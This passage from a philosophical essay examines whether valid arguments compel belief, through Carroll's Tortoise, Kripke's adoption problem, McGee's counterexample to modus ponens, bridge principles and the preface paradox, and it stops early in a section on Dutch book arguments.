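Boghossian tries to explain this, starting from an ordinary inference. He believes that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall today. He sees from the calendar that it is the 20th and concludes that she is playing today. He then asks what justifies him in drawing this conclusion.

A step's validity alone doesn't justify taking it, as Prawitz's one-step proof of the Pythagorean theorem showed. Boghossian gives the example of someone who has never heard of Fermat's Last Theorem and infers an instance of it in a single step. The step is valid, but this person isn't justified in taking it.

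So perhaps the reasoner must also be able to tell, on reflection, that the premises support the conclusion. This requirement brings back Carroll's problem. Suppose Boghossian knows that every inference by modus ponens is valid. To apply this knowledge to his inference about Argerich, he has to reason that if an inference has this form it is valid, that his inference has this form, and that his inference is therefore valid. That reasoning itself uses modus ponens, so he would need to be justified in using the rule before he could use his knowledge about it to justify his inference.

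The British philosopher Crispin Wright has suggested a way out, though he doesn't endorse it. Seeing that an inference is valid might justify the conclusion directly, as seeing the sky justifies the belief that it is blue. Boghossian replies that a person still has to make an inference, even if it goes unstated, to get from "if the premises are true, she must be playing" to "I am justified in believing that she is playing".

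He concludes that some reasoning is "blind but blameless". A person may follow certain basic rules without being able to defend them. These are the rules someone must follow to have the relevant concept, provided the concept is not defective.

To show what he means by "defective", Boghossian invents a theorist who thinks that water consists of some other stuff, which consists of H₂O. The theorist names this stuff "aqua" and insists that nobody has the concept unless they are willing to infer "this is aqua" from "this is water", so nobody can use the word without believing the theory. A more careful theorist would have said that if there is any such stuff, its name is "aqua". People could then use the word while doubting that aqua exists. But "if" itself can't be given this safeguard, because stating the safeguard requires "if". Using modus ponens without a safeguard is therefore not irresponsible.

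I find the argument ingenious, but it shows only that Achilles may infer Z without first defending modus ponens. The Tortoise was asking why it must infer Z. *Knowledge of Validity* describes a similar limit on arguments for modus ponens that themselves use modus ponens. These arguments are no use against a sceptic who refuses the rule, and their defenders don't recommend them for that, but think they help people who already use the rule justify their belief that it is valid. Boghossian has since become less confident, and warned in *What is inference?* (2012) that a correct understanding of inference threatens to undermine the kind of story he had told about concepts.

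### Going as one chooses

Wittgenstein's remark, quoted by Cozzo, that one can presumably go as one chooses begins a longer exchange. The journal *Analysis* printed more of it in *The Hardness of the Logical 'Must'* (1960). An objector says that anyone who wants to stay in accord with the rules has to go this way. The other speaker replies, "Not at all, I call *this* 'accord'." The objector complains that the speaker must then have changed the meaning of "accord" or of the rule. The speaker asks who decides what counts as changing and what counts as staying the same. Wittgenstein concludes that "somebody may reply like a rational person and yet not be playing our game".

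He concedes that a written rule can't stop anybody from applying it in an odd way, and that a second rule about how to apply the first could be misapplied too, much as D was no more help than C. Cozzo quotes the philosopher David Pears, who compares a reasoner with a locomotive. A locomotive can't choose whether to stay on the rails, but the compulsion a person feels in following a chain of inferences is self-imposed.

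But Wittgenstein doesn't concede that every way of going on is equally good. A chess player can push a bishop straight down the board, but the opponent doesn't have to treat it as a move in chess. Likewise, someone who accepts A and B but goes no further has stopped doing geometry, and hasn't shown that Euclid's step is optional in it. One can still ask why anyone should want to play our game and not the Tortoise's. Cozzo answers that we want to know the truth. The Tortoise can't learn it from a proof without drawing conclusions.

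### Taking up a rule by being told it

The Tortoise refuses to cooperate, but in 1974 the American philosopher Saul Kripke asked what would happen if it were trying to help. He chose universal instantiation, the rule that lets a person infer from "all ravens are black" that a particular raven is black.

Cohnitz and Nicolai's *How to adopt a logic* quotes a passage in which Kripke imagines a man who believes that all ravens are black but doesn't see that anything follows about a raven locked in a dark room. Kripke tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and the man takes his word for it. He also agrees that "all ravens are black" is a universal statement and that "this raven is black" is an instance of it. When Kripke asks him to put these together, he says he isn't entirely sure.

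The man is stuck because the principle is itself a universal statement. To apply it, he would have to reason as follows:

- All universal statements imply each of their instances.
- "All ravens are black" is a universal statement.
- Therefore, "all ravens are black" implies each of its instances.

That is universal instantiation, which he can't do. Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, named this the adoption problem. People who already reason by such a rule don't need to adopt it, and people who don't cannot adopt it just by accepting that it is correct.

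Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, set the problem out as four claims that cannot all be true:

- To adopt a rule rationally is to begin following it because one has accepted it as correct.
- A person can begin in this way only by using the rule as a premise in an inference about the case at hand.
- For some basic rules, that inference is an instance of the very rule in question.
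- A person can rationally adopt any rule of logic, including the basic ones.

Philosophers have tried giving up each of them. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, treat inference as a skill, as Ryle did, so they don't think a person has to accept a rule to start using it. A coach could tell Kripke's man when to infer what until he could do it himself. People surely learn many skills this way. The usual objection is that the training might change his habits without giving him any reason to change them, in which case the change would be no more rational than if a pill had caused it.

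Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, deny that following a rule always requires an inference. A tennis player can decide to come to the net on first serves and stay back on second serves, and then do so all afternoon without inferring what the plan requires. This blocks Kripke's argument as they reconstruct it. But they think a different problem remains, because any statement of universal instantiation has to contain "all" or something equivalent. If the man's existing understanding of "all" doesn't include drawing conclusions about particular ravens, he can't learn to draw them from the statement. If it does, he has discovered something he was already committed to and has not adopted anything.

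Cohnitz and Nicolai think the problem affects very little. They imagine someone who has never inferred "something is white" from "this piece of paper is white". This person can learn the rule from a statement of it, because applying the statement requires modus ponens and the ability to fit a particular sentence into a general pattern, but not the rule itself. Anyone who already has a logic has basic skills like these, so the actual proposals for changing logic don't run into Kripke's difficulty.

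Kripke's man is not irrational, at least not in the way the Tortoise seems to be, because he isn't refusing anything. Telling him that he must accept the conclusion would be pointless. A proof can compel only readers who already reason by its most basic steps, and no proof could have taught them to reason that way.

### McGee's election

Unlike the Tortoise and Kripke's man, who are fictional, Vann McGee is a distinguished American logician. In *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens* (1985), he argued that the rule sometimes leads from premises one has good reason to believe to a conclusion one should not believe.

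His best-known example is the American presidential election of 1980. Shortly before the vote, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter. Another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. Consider this argument:

1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. Therefore, if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

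There were only two Republicans in the race, so the first premise was safe. The polls supported the second. But people who had seen the polls thought that if Reagan didn't win, Carter would.

Some made-up numbers help to show what is going on. Suppose a voter has a credence of 0.75 that Reagan will win, 0.24 that Carter will and 0.01 that Anderson will. Her credence that a Republican will win is 0.76. To see how confident she is of the conclusion, suppose that Reagan doesn't win and ask how likely Anderson is:

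0.01 / (0.24 + 0.01) = 0.04.

The same method gives the first premise a value of 1, because if a Republican wins and it isn't Reagan, it has to be Anderson. So she is certain of one premise, fairly confident of the other, and nearly certain that the conclusion is false. But if one premise of a valid argument is certain, coherent credence in the conclusion can't be lower than credence in the other premise. Either this argument is invalid, or 0.04 is not her credence in its conclusion.

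Many logicians would say that it isn't. They read "if P, then Q" as the material conditional, which is true whenever P is false or Q is true. On this reading, the conclusion means "Reagan or Anderson will win". The voter's credence in that is 0.76, and the argument is valid. McGee accepts that logicians may use "if" in this way but denies that the rest of us do. Merely expecting Reagan to win would not lead anyone who had seen the polls to agree that Anderson will win if Reagan doesn't.

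McGee's theorem about conditionals explains why the example is hard to dismiss. People who accept "if P and Q, then R" are normally willing to accept "if P, then if Q, then R". Logicians call this principle exportation. Suppose that the ordinary "if" obeys both exportation and modus ponens, and that "if P, then Q" is true whenever Q follows logically from P. Let M be the claim "P is false or Q is true". Then:

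- Q follows from M and P together, so "if M and P, then Q" is true.
- By exportation, "if M, then if P, then Q" is true.
- By modus ponens, "if P, then Q" follows from M.

Conversely, M follows from "if P, then Q", because modus ponens never leads from truth to falsehood and so rules out a true P with a false Q. The ordinary "if" would then be equivalent to the material one. Anyone who thinks the ordinary "if" means something stronger has to give up one of the assumptions. McGee restricts modus ponens, but he still trusts it for simple conditionals, which contain no other conditional. C is a simple conditional, so his restriction would not support the Tortoise.

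One can also try to keep the rule by redescribing the example. McGee himself points out that a logician could translate the first premise as "if a Republican wins and Reagan doesn't, Anderson will". The argument would still be bad, but it would no longer be an instance of modus ponens.

*From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox* traces the puzzle to the nature of belief. In a large lottery, a person can be nearly certain that each ticket will lose and certain that one of them will win. If believing something just means having a high enough credence in it, a rational person will not always believe what follows from their beliefs. The paper argues that a slightly modified version of McGee's election has the same structure. On this view, his readers can withhold belief from the conclusion without faulting modus ponens. Logicians have not settled the matter, and Lo Guercio and Rubin (2024)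 were still re-examining the examples almost forty years later.

### Every vixen is a vixen

If McGee understands "if", understanding it does not guarantee accepting every instance of modus ponens. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson presses this kind of objection in his exchange with Boghossian, where he challenges the account of concepts on which Boghossian relies. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he goes further, arguing that a competent speaker can reject even the sentence "every vixen is a vixen".

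Williamson describes two such speakers. Peter holds that "every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F. He also believes a conspiracy theory that foxes have never existed, so he denies that every vixen is a vixen. Stephen rejects both views, but he worries about vague words. He thinks that some evolutionary ancestors of foxes were borderline cases, neither clearly vixens nor clearly not. In his view, "if this is a vixen, then this is a vixen" is neither true nor false of such an animal, so "every vixen is a vixen" is not true either.

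Both men speak ordinary English and can discuss foxes with their neighbours, explain their reasons and follow objections. It would be odd to say that neither knows what "every" means. If Stephen changed his mind about vagueness next week, we would not say that he had finally learned the word. Peter's view of "every" isn't unusual, since medieval logicians read "all fishes have backbones" in much the same way.

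*Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* describes Williamson's official target as a strict link, on which anyone who understands the sentence necessarily accepts it, and points out that understanding and acceptance could be connected in other ways. An opponent of Williamson could instead make the weaker claim that everyone who understands the sentence has some inclination to accept it, which a theory can override. Williamson rejects this version too, but it is less obvious that his examples refute it. Peter and Stephen may both have felt the inclination before they took up philosophy. Similarly, a defender of Boghossian could say that McGee has the concept "if" because he still uses modus ponens for simple conditionals.

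These weaker claims help Achilles little. When someone rejects an obvious step, we can reasonably suspect that they have misunderstood a word. But we would have to talk to them to find out, and some will turn out to understand it perfectly well.

### Irrational or only mistaken?

If modus ponens is valid without exception and every vixen is a vixen, then McGee and Stephen are wrong, but it doesn't follow that they are irrational. McGee has examples that puzzle almost everyone who reads them, and a proof that his opponents must also give something up. Stephen has a theory about a real problem, and he accepts its consequences. Their errors would be the kind that careful people make when a subject is hard. Peter is a worse case, but his fault is believing an unreliable website about foxes.

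The Tortoise has no theory on which Euclid's step fails. It gives no example of anything that goes wrong, grants that Z must be true if its premises are, and makes inferences of the same kind when it wants to win an argument. If it also wants to know whether the two sides are equal, I think it is irrational.

Prawitz's slogan is too strong. Someone who accepts the premises of a valid inference can reject its conclusion without being irrational if they have a serious reason to doubt the inference, even if that reason turns out to be a bad one. Cozzo can easily accept this, because in his account an inference compels only as long as it stands up to the objections people raise. It is harder to accept for anyone who hoped that validity alone would compel agreement.

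The geometer can accept it too, at least in Hobbes's case. Hobbes has checked every step and objects to none, so he can't claim McGee's excuse.

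## Does a valid argument settle what to believe?

Even if Hobbes accepts every step in Euclid's proof, a sceptic can deny that he has to believe the theorem, because he could give up an axiom instead. The philosopher Gilbert Harman used this point to challenge the old idea that logic teaches people how to reason.

### What follows and what to believe

Harman separated logic from what he called a theory of reasoning. Logicians study relations between statements. Whether one statement follows from others never changes and doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A theory of reasoning would cover when people should form, keep or drop a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject quotes his conclusion that "logical principles are not directly rules of belief revision".

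Elizabeth's neighbour believes her when she says she has never owned a Saturn, but the neighbour's beliefs still entail that she owns one, because adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid. Logicians call this monotonicity. Good reasoning isn't monotonic, because new evidence often gives people reason to abandon an old belief. Blake-Turner and Russell (2018), in *Logical pluralism without the normativity*, add that facts about what follows from what don't show which of several conflicting beliefs to drop. The neighbour has to work that out in some other way, perhaps by trying to remember what was in the garage.

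If logic is not itself a theory of reasoning, some principle has to connect the two. The obvious candidates are:

- The implication principle: if your beliefs logically imply a claim, you ought to believe that claim.
- The consistency principle: you ought not to have logically inconsistent beliefs.

The implication principle and the consistency principle make different demands. Someone who believed every claim would satisfy the implication principle. Someone who believed both premises about Elizabeth but had no opinion about the Saturn would satisfy the consistency principle. Steinberger (2017), in *Consequence and normative guidance*, shows that the implication principle nevertheless leads to the consistency principle if disbelieving a claim amounts to believing its negation and nobody ought to believe and disbelieve the same claim.

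The neighbour's case shows why. Two of the neighbour's beliefs imply that Elizabeth owns a Saturn, so the implication principle requires the neighbour to believe that she does. But the neighbour already believes that she doesn't, and so would have to believe and disbelieve the same claim. Any inconsistent set of beliefs produces this clash, because all but one of the beliefs together imply that the remaining one is false.

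### What is wrong with the simple principles

The neighbour's case is also an objection to the implication principle, which allows only for adding beliefs, not for giving up a premise.

John Broome, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that because every claim follows from itself, the implication principle entails that anyone who believes a claim ought to believe it. Hattiangadi's *Is Logic Normative?* gives the example of someone who just happens to believe, without any evidence, that the number of stars is even. According to the principle, this person ought to believe it. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection. Weakening "ought to believe" to "has a reason to believe" doesn't help much, because believing something on a whim isn't even a weak reason to believe it.

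Harman's favourite complaint was that believing every consequence of one's beliefs would clutter the mind. If Vienna is the capital of Austria, it follows that Vienna is the capital of Austria or Stalin was a lizard. Adding "or pigs can fly" gives another consequence, and one can keep adding more without end. A person who tried to believe them all would have no time for anything else. Hartry Field, an American philosopher of logic, offers a partial answer. He counts people as implicitly believing whatever they are disposed to believe when the question comes up, and most people would assent to the sentence about Vienna and the lizard if they heard it. But some consequences are too long for any human being to take in, so no one could assent to them.

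The principle also demands more than people can do. The shortest proofs of some theorems of arithmetic have more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. If people ought to do only what they can do, then not everyone who believes the axioms ought to believe these theorems. The consistency principle has the same problem, since a contradiction in someone's beliefs can be too hard for anyone to find.

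### The preface paradox

In 1965, the logician David Makinson published a case that is harder to dismiss as a complaint about human limits. The complaints above leave open the reply that a person with unlimited time and memory should still follow both principles.

In Steinberger's version, an author has written a book about aardvarks. She has checked each claim carefully and believes it. But she also knows that long books by careful people nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers surely contains some too. She believes every claim in the book and also believes that at least one of them is false. These beliefs cannot all be true. Yet she has no reason to stop believing any particular claim, and it would be arrogant to delete that sentence from the preface.

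Credences make her position look much less strange. Suppose that the book contains 300 claims, that she has a credence of 0.99 in each, and that the claims are independent, so that learning whether some are true would not change her confidence in the others. Her credence that they are all true should then be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

She should be about 95 per cent confident that the book contains a mistake, and she should expect about three of them (300 × 0.01). She has little reason to doubt any single claim, but the small doubts add up. Her credence that all the claims are true would be about 0.97 if there were only three, and it drops below one half at the sixty-ninth.

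The figure depends heavily on the claims being independent. If every claim came from a single field notebook that was either wholly reliable or wholly invented, the claims would be all true or all false, and her credence in the whole book could be 0.99. Real books fall between full independence and full dependence.

Both simple principles go wrong here. The implication principle requires the author to believe that her whole book is correct, though her credence in that is only about 0.05. The consistency principle requires her to give up either the apology or at least one well-researched claim about aardvarks. A reader with perfect memory, unlimited patience and the same evidence would be in the same position, so ordinary human weakness is not the cause.

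John MacFarlane, a philosopher at Berkeley, has suggested that the author ought to be both consistent and modest but cannot be both. Others think that she has a real reason to be consistent but that modesty outweighs it. A stronger view is that believing each of 300 claims gives her no reason at all to believe their conjunction. The arithmetic supports this view if only her uncertainty about the separate claims matters.

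Hattiangadi changes the example so that the arithmetic no longer helps. Sita writes a book of mathematics in which every statement happens to be a necessary truth. If people ought to have credence 1 in every necessary truth, Sita ought to have credence 1 in each statement, and therefore in all of them together, since 1³⁰⁰ is 1. But she is an accomplished mathematician who sometimes catches herself making mistakes, so she has excellent evidence that the book contains one. It is surely good advice for Sita not to be certain of each theorem, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a rational person is certain of every mathematical truth.

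### Eighteen bridge principles

The failure of two simple principles doesn't show that no principle would work. In a 2004 manuscript that philosophers cite constantly although he never published it, MacFarlane set out the alternatives systematically. He calls them bridge principles, because each is supposed to carry us from a fact about what follows from what to a claim about what someone ought to believe. He builds them by making three choices:

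- Strength: the principle can be about what a person ought to believe, may believe, or has a reason to believe.
- Polarity: it can concern believing the conclusion, or merely not disbelieving it.
- Scope: the word "ought" (or "may", or "reason") can cover the conclusion alone, the whole conditional, or the premises and the conclusion separately.

Three strengths, two polarities and three scopes make 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 principles.

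Scope is the least familiar of these choices. Write P for "you believe the premises", C for "you believe the conclusion" and O for "it ought to be that". The options are then:

- Narrow scope: if P, then O(C).
- Wide scope: O(if P, then C).
- Both parts: if O(P), then O(C).

The rule against drinking and driving has wide scope. People ought not to do both, and they can obey by staying sober or by taking the bus. The rule alone doesn't imply that any particular person ought to take the bus.

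The implication principle is a narrow-scope, positive "ought": if you believe the premises of a valid argument, you ought to believe its conclusion. Its most popular rival is a wide-scope, negative "ought": you ought not to believe the premises while disbelieving the conclusion. The objections affect the two principles very differently.

| Objection | Narrow: if you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion | Wide: you ought not to believe the premises and disbelieve the conclusion |
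|---|---|---|
| Belief revision | Fails. The neighbour has to believe in the Saturn. | Survives. The neighbour can drop a premise. |
| Bootstrapping | Fails. Whims become obligations. | Survives. It only forbids believing and disbelieving the same claim. |
| Clutter | Fails. | Survives. Ignoring a claim is not disbelieving it. |
| Excessive demands | Fails. | Survives in part. Nobody has to find every theorem, but someone may disbelieve one with no way of discovering the mistake. |
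| Preface | Fails. | Fails. The author believes each claim and disbelieves their conjunction. |

There are two possible repairs to the wide principle. One is to apply it only to consequences that a person knows about. MacFarlane objects that people could then free themselves to believe incoherent things by staying ignorant of logic. The other is to replace "ought" with "has a reason", so that modesty can outweigh consistency in the preface case. But then someone with enough contrary evidence could acceptably believe two simple claims and disbelieve their conjunction, and most people think there is always something wrong with this. Evershed (2021), in *Another way logic might be normative*, observes that MacFarlane's tests conflict, so no principle could pass them all. This holds even when further choices, such as whether to constrain beliefs or credences, raise the number of principles from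 18 to 72.

The wide principle is also too weak to help Achilles. The Tortoise never claims that Z is false. It declines to form a view, so it complies with the principle. Hobbes violates the principle only because he goes further and calls the theorem impossible.

A positive version of the rule would say that you ought to ensure that if you believe the premises, you believe the conclusion. The Tortoise would violate this version too. The problem of clutter then returns, although one can limit the rule to conclusions that a person has reason to consider. Hattiangadi finds a stranger problem, which is that everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so someone with contradictory beliefs could comply either by giving one of them up or by believing everything. Forming the belief that snakes ride bicycles would be a step towards full compliance. Limiting the rule to conclusions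 worth considering excludes the belief about snakes, but the problem remains when someone with contradictory beliefs is wondering about something important.

### Moore's reversal

The wide principle treats every way of removing a clash alike. Hobbes could comply by accepting the theorem, by rejecting the parallel postulate, or by deciding for no reason that right angles don't exist. Niko Kolodny, another philosopher at Berkeley, concludes that when two beliefs contradict each other, the evidence fails to support at least one of them, and the fault lies in that belief, not in the incoherence itself. Someone who resolved the contradiction by dropping the well-supported belief would achieve only "psychic tidiness". Broome replies that this assumes the evidence never leaves a free choice between a claim and its negation. But even if it sometimes does, Kolodny is right that a person should usually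 have some reason for giving up one belief rather than another.

A famous dispute about knowledge is over which belief to give up. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore considered arguments from some of David Hume's principles to the conclusion that nobody knows that material things exist. In lectures in 1910 and 1911, Moore pointed to a pencil. He said that he knew it existed, that he couldn't have known this if Hume's principles were true, and that at least one of them was therefore false.

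Evershed discusses a more recent sceptical argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If you know that you are reading, you know that you are not a brain in a vat with a computer supplying its experiences.
2. You don't know that you are not a brain in a vat.
3. Therefore, you don't know that you are reading.

Someone who follows Moore keeps the first premise and argues that you know that you are reading, so you also know that you are not a brain in a vat. This argument is also valid. If a conclusion follows from some premises, then the premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true, so if all but one of these statements are true, the remaining one is false. An argument can therefore be reversed to reject any one of its premises, and an argument with ten premises has ten reversals. The philosopher of religion William Rowe named this kind of reversal "the G. E. Moore shift".

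Both sides satisfy the wide principle, so they have to compare the statements themselves. Moore did this explicitly in a later essay on scepticism, where he concluded that none of the sceptic's assumptions was as certain as his own knowledge that he was holding a pencil.

Some made-up numbers show how the comparison could work. Before noticing any clash, a follower of Moore has a credence of 0.99 in the first premise, 0.7 in the second, and 0.99 in the claim that they know they are reading. If we treat the three as independent at this stage, the credence that all of them are true is

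0.99 × 0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 0.686.

The valid argument shows that they cannot all be true. Removing that possibility leaves a total probability of 0.314, of which 0.3 comes from cases where the second premise is false. The follower's credence that the second premise is false should therefore rise from 0.3 to 0.3/0.314, or about 0.96. Their credence that they know they are reading falls only from 0.99 to about 0.97.

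Someone else might have a credence of 0.99 in each of the sceptic's premises and only 0.9 in the claim that they know they are reading. The same calculation lowers their credence in that claim to about 0.15. Both people have responded sensibly to the same argument, but they moved in opposite directions because they started from different credences. The argument's validity doesn't show whether those starting credences were reasonable.

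### Good reversals and evasions

Scientists sometimes rightly reject an argument's premise because its conclusion is implausible. In September 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, had reached a laboratory in Italy about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. If the measurements were right, something had travelled faster than light. Most physicists decided that the measurements were wrong, even though they couldn't say where the mistake was, because they had a century of independent evidence for relativity. The following year the team found a loose fibre-optic cable that accounted for most of the discrepancy.

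A man might agree that four pints of beer put anyone his size over the legal limit for driving, and that he has drunk four pints, but then conclude that the rule must be wrong because he feels fine. His argument has the same form as the physicists', but feeling fine is poor evidence of sobriety, especially in someone who has been drinking. Someone who stops believing a premise also stops using it in other cases, but this man would probably still apply the rule to a friend who wanted to drive.

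A person can reasonably reverse a valid argument, rejecting a premise because they reject the conclusion, if their independent grounds for rejecting the conclusion are stronger than the grounds for some premise. They don't have to identify the faulty premise at once, but they are committed to thinking there is one, and the reversal becomes less reasonable the longer competent people look for it without finding it.

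Astonishment at a conclusion is seldom enough reason to reject a proof, at least a short one. In 1877 Georg Cantor proved that a line segment contains as many points as a square. He wrote to Richard Dedekind, "I see it, but I don't believe it." He had asked Dedekind to check the argument, and Dedekind had already found a gap in an earlier version, which Cantor repaired. Cantor didn't infer that one of his premises was false. His disbelief was a good reason to check the proof again, but it would not have justified rejecting the proof after the check.

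Hobbes is in a weaker position than Cantor. If he had measured many right-angled triangles and found that they broke the theorem, he could reasonably have rejected the parallel postulate. He has no such measurements, and a triangle with sides of three, four and five feet would count against him. He also has not reversed the argument, because he still believes every axiom.

Moore's case is harder to judge. Critics say that he begs the question, because the sceptic disputes that he knows about the pencil. This complaint is fair if Moore was trying to convert the sceptic, but it has less force if he was deciding what to believe himself, because he found the sceptic's premises less credible than the claim they were meant to overturn. He would still be better off with an explanation of why a false premise seems so plausible.

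People sometimes can't tell which belief to give up. Harman's example was the liar paradox, which arises from sentences such as "this sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is. The ordinary beliefs about truth that lead to this contradiction all seem obvious. Evershed quotes Harman's advice to admit that the beliefs are inconsistent and avoid exploiting the inconsistency when drawing conclusions. Most people who have met the paradox already do this. They go on calling sentences true and false, and don't use the paradox to prove absurd claims. They would be evading the problem only if they denied that anything was wrong.

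### Advice, ideals and blame

Philosophers have continued to look for a bridge principle that works, but Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, argues that they have not all been looking for the same thing. In his example, someone lends a bicycle to a friend whose car has broken down, and the friend dies in an accident on the way to work. By a strict utilitarian standard, on which the right act is the one with the best consequences, lending the bicycle was wrong. But nobody would blame the lender, and the advice to "do whatever will have the best consequences" would have been useless to the lender when deciding.

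Bridge principles can serve as advice to a reasoner, as an ideal standard for a set of beliefs, or as a basis for praise and blame. Steinberger calls these directives, evaluations and appraisals. An objection to one may not apply to another. Trivial consequences that would clutter the mind and theorems that nobody could derive are problems for directives but not for evaluations, because an ideal can be sound even if nobody can live up to it. Blame depends on the person and the setting. For example, a logic teacher may criticise a student for missing a consequence that a passer-by could not have seen.

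On this reading, Harman was asking for advice and Field was describing an ideal, so both could be right. Field proposed that a person's doubt about a valid argument's conclusion should never exceed the sum of their doubts about its premises. The aardvark author satisfies this principle, because her 300 doubts of 0.01 add up to 3 and no doubt can exceed 1. But hardly anyone knows their own credences precisely enough to reason this way.

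For advice, Steinberger prefers to say that people have a reason to respect the consequences they can see, and that the strength of this reason depends on the context. It is almost a strict requirement when only a few beliefs are in play, but modesty can override it when there are hundreds, as in the preface case.

Evershed doubts that the number of beliefs is what matters. Someone might believe that 1 is less than 2, that 2 is less than 3, and so on up to 10,000. On learning that "less than" carries over from each step to the next, they ought to conclude that 1 is less than 10,000, despite the thousands of premises. The sceptical argument has only two premises, yet many people feel torn about it. These are good counterexamples to a rule based on the number of beliefs. They suggest that accumulated doubt is what excuses the aardvark author, since someone who is certain of each step in the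 count has no doubts to accumulate.

Evershed's own proposal begins with a rule about invalid arguments. If a conclusion doesn't follow from some premises, a person ought not to form a belief in it by deducing it from them. As an ideal, the rule applies whenever the conclusion doesn't follow. As advice, it applies when the person judges, as best they can, that the conclusion doesn't follow. As a basis for blame, it applies when they ought to recognise that it doesn't. Someone who habitually deduces from a wet street that it rained breaks the rule, but a person can expect the sun to rise because it always has without breaking it, since they aren't attempting a deduction.

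The proposal escapes the usual objections because it never requires anyone to believe anything. The aardvark author can keep all her beliefs, and the neighbour can drop any premise. But for the same reason, the Tortoise and Hobbes don't violate it, since they refuse a good step without taking a bad one. The rule may also be too easy to get around. Evershed allows that people often leave obvious premises unstated, as when they deduce that Ann is taller than Carl from the premises that Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl. That is surely right, but a careless reasoner could defend almost any invalid step by claiming an unstated premise, and the fault would then be a false belief rather than a bad deduction.

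### Where the "ought" comes from

Gillian Russell thinks the search for bridge principles rests on a mistake about logic. In her part of the joint paper with Blake-Turner, she compares logic with physics. Newton's second law equates force with mass times acceleration, so anyone who believes a force is 24 newtons ought not to believe that the mass times the acceleration is something else. Yet nobody concludes from this that physics is a theory of how to think. The "ought" comes from combining the physics with a general rule that people should believe only what is true. The same rule, combined with facts about what follows from what, explains why inconsistent beliefs are a fault.

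Russell's argument against bridge principles is a dilemma. If a bridge principle followed from facts about validity alone, those facts would have consequences about what people ought to believe, even though they depend only on what sentences mean and when they are true. Russell rejects this option because she accepts Hume's view that no "ought" follows from purely descriptive facts. If the bridge principle instead depends on a further rule about belief, its authority comes from that rule, and logic is no more normative than arithmetic. In *Logic isn’t Normative*, Russell (2020) distinguishes three ways in which a theory can be entangled with claims about what people ought to do. She argues that logic is entangled only in the weakest way, which doesn't require logic itself to be normative.

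Hattiangadi reaches a similar verdict by asking what someone must accept to understand the word "valid". Harman understood the word, yet denied that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs imply. Hattiangadi finds that a competent logician could also reject each of the other principles she examines without misunderstanding validity. This shows that the principles are not part of what "valid" means. One of them could still be true, just as a moral rule can be true without being part of any word's meaning.

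On Russell's view, Hobbes still breaks the rule about truth, because he believes the axioms and denies the theorem, so at least one of his beliefs is false. But the aardvark book's author breaks it too, and nobody wants to criticise that author, which suggests that the rule sets an ideal and doesn't give advice. The rule also can't explain what is wrong with the Tortoise, since someone who draws no conclusions can easily believe only truths.

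In *Logic and norms of reasoning*, McHugh (2026) separates norms for reasoning from norms for belief and argues that logic supplies norms for reasoning in a straightforward way that avoids the standard objections. The neighbour's case shows why the distinction might help. The neighbour would be reasoning correctly in moving from the two premises to the conclusion about the Saturn, but it would be a mistake to end up believing that conclusion.

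Maximilian van Remmen, writing in *Philosophical Studies* in 2026, accepts the arguments that logic adds nothing of its own to the standards for judging a person's beliefs at a given moment. But he thinks that facts about what follows do guide people who are trying to find something out, and that there is a strong case for giving logic its own authority in inquiry. This view fits the Tortoise better than a rule about avoiding falsehoods does. If the Tortoise wants to know whether the two sides of the triangle are equal, it inquires badly by never drawing the conclusion. Hobbes was also inquiring when he followed Euclid's references back through the book. He could have ended by accepting the theorem or by looking for a fault in the parallel postulate, but he stopped without doing either.

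## How does a Dutch book make inconsistency costly?

The gambler's complaint about Hobbes rests on mathematics that Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out independently. De Finetti gave the bookie a much larger role.

Ramsey measured people's beliefs by their choices. As the philosopher Alan Hájek explains in a survey also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be represented as choosing whatever has the highest expected value, according to some set of coherent credences. One condition is that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Ramsey added that people whose credences obey the laws of probability have "a further measure of consistency", because nobody can make a book against them. Hájek knows of no record that Ramsey proved this.

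De Finetti identified a person's credence with their betting price, and he called credences coherent if no set of bets at those prices guarantees the person a loss. This definition matches the one in terms of the probability axioms if the Dutch book theorem and its converse are both true.

In *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions*, Maggis (2023) argues that de Finetti's 1931 paper on subjective probability also laid the foundations of arbitrage theory, a branch of finance. Arbitrage is making a riskless profit from inconsistent prices, for example by buying a currency in one market and selling it for more in another. A bookie with a Dutch book profits in the same way from the inconsistent prices one person puts on bets.

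Nobody is sure where the name comes from. Some people credit the canny Dutch merchants of the seventeenth century, which Hájek considers speculative. In a Dutch book, a person's credences fix the odds and the bookie chooses the bets, which reverses the usual roles of bookie and customer at a racetrack.

### The losing bets

The proof of the Dutch book theorem gives the bookie a recipe for exploiting a violation of each axiom.

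Suppose someone has a credence of −0.10 that it will rain tomorrow. It is hard to imagine what this would be like, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that keeping credences between 0 and 1 may be a notational convention rather than a rule of rationality. But a negative price for a bet makes sense, because selling a bet for −10 cents means paying somebody 10 cents to take it. The seller loses the 10 cents either way and owes another dollar if it rains.

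Suppose someone violates normalization by having a credence of 0.90 that it will either rain or not rain. They will sell a bet that pays $1 if this is true for 90 cents, and they will certainly have to pay out the dollar, losing 10 cents. If their credence were 1.10, they would buy the bet for $1.10 and get $1 back, again losing 10 cents.

| Credence | Bet | Result if it rains | Result if it doesn't |
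|---|---|---|---|
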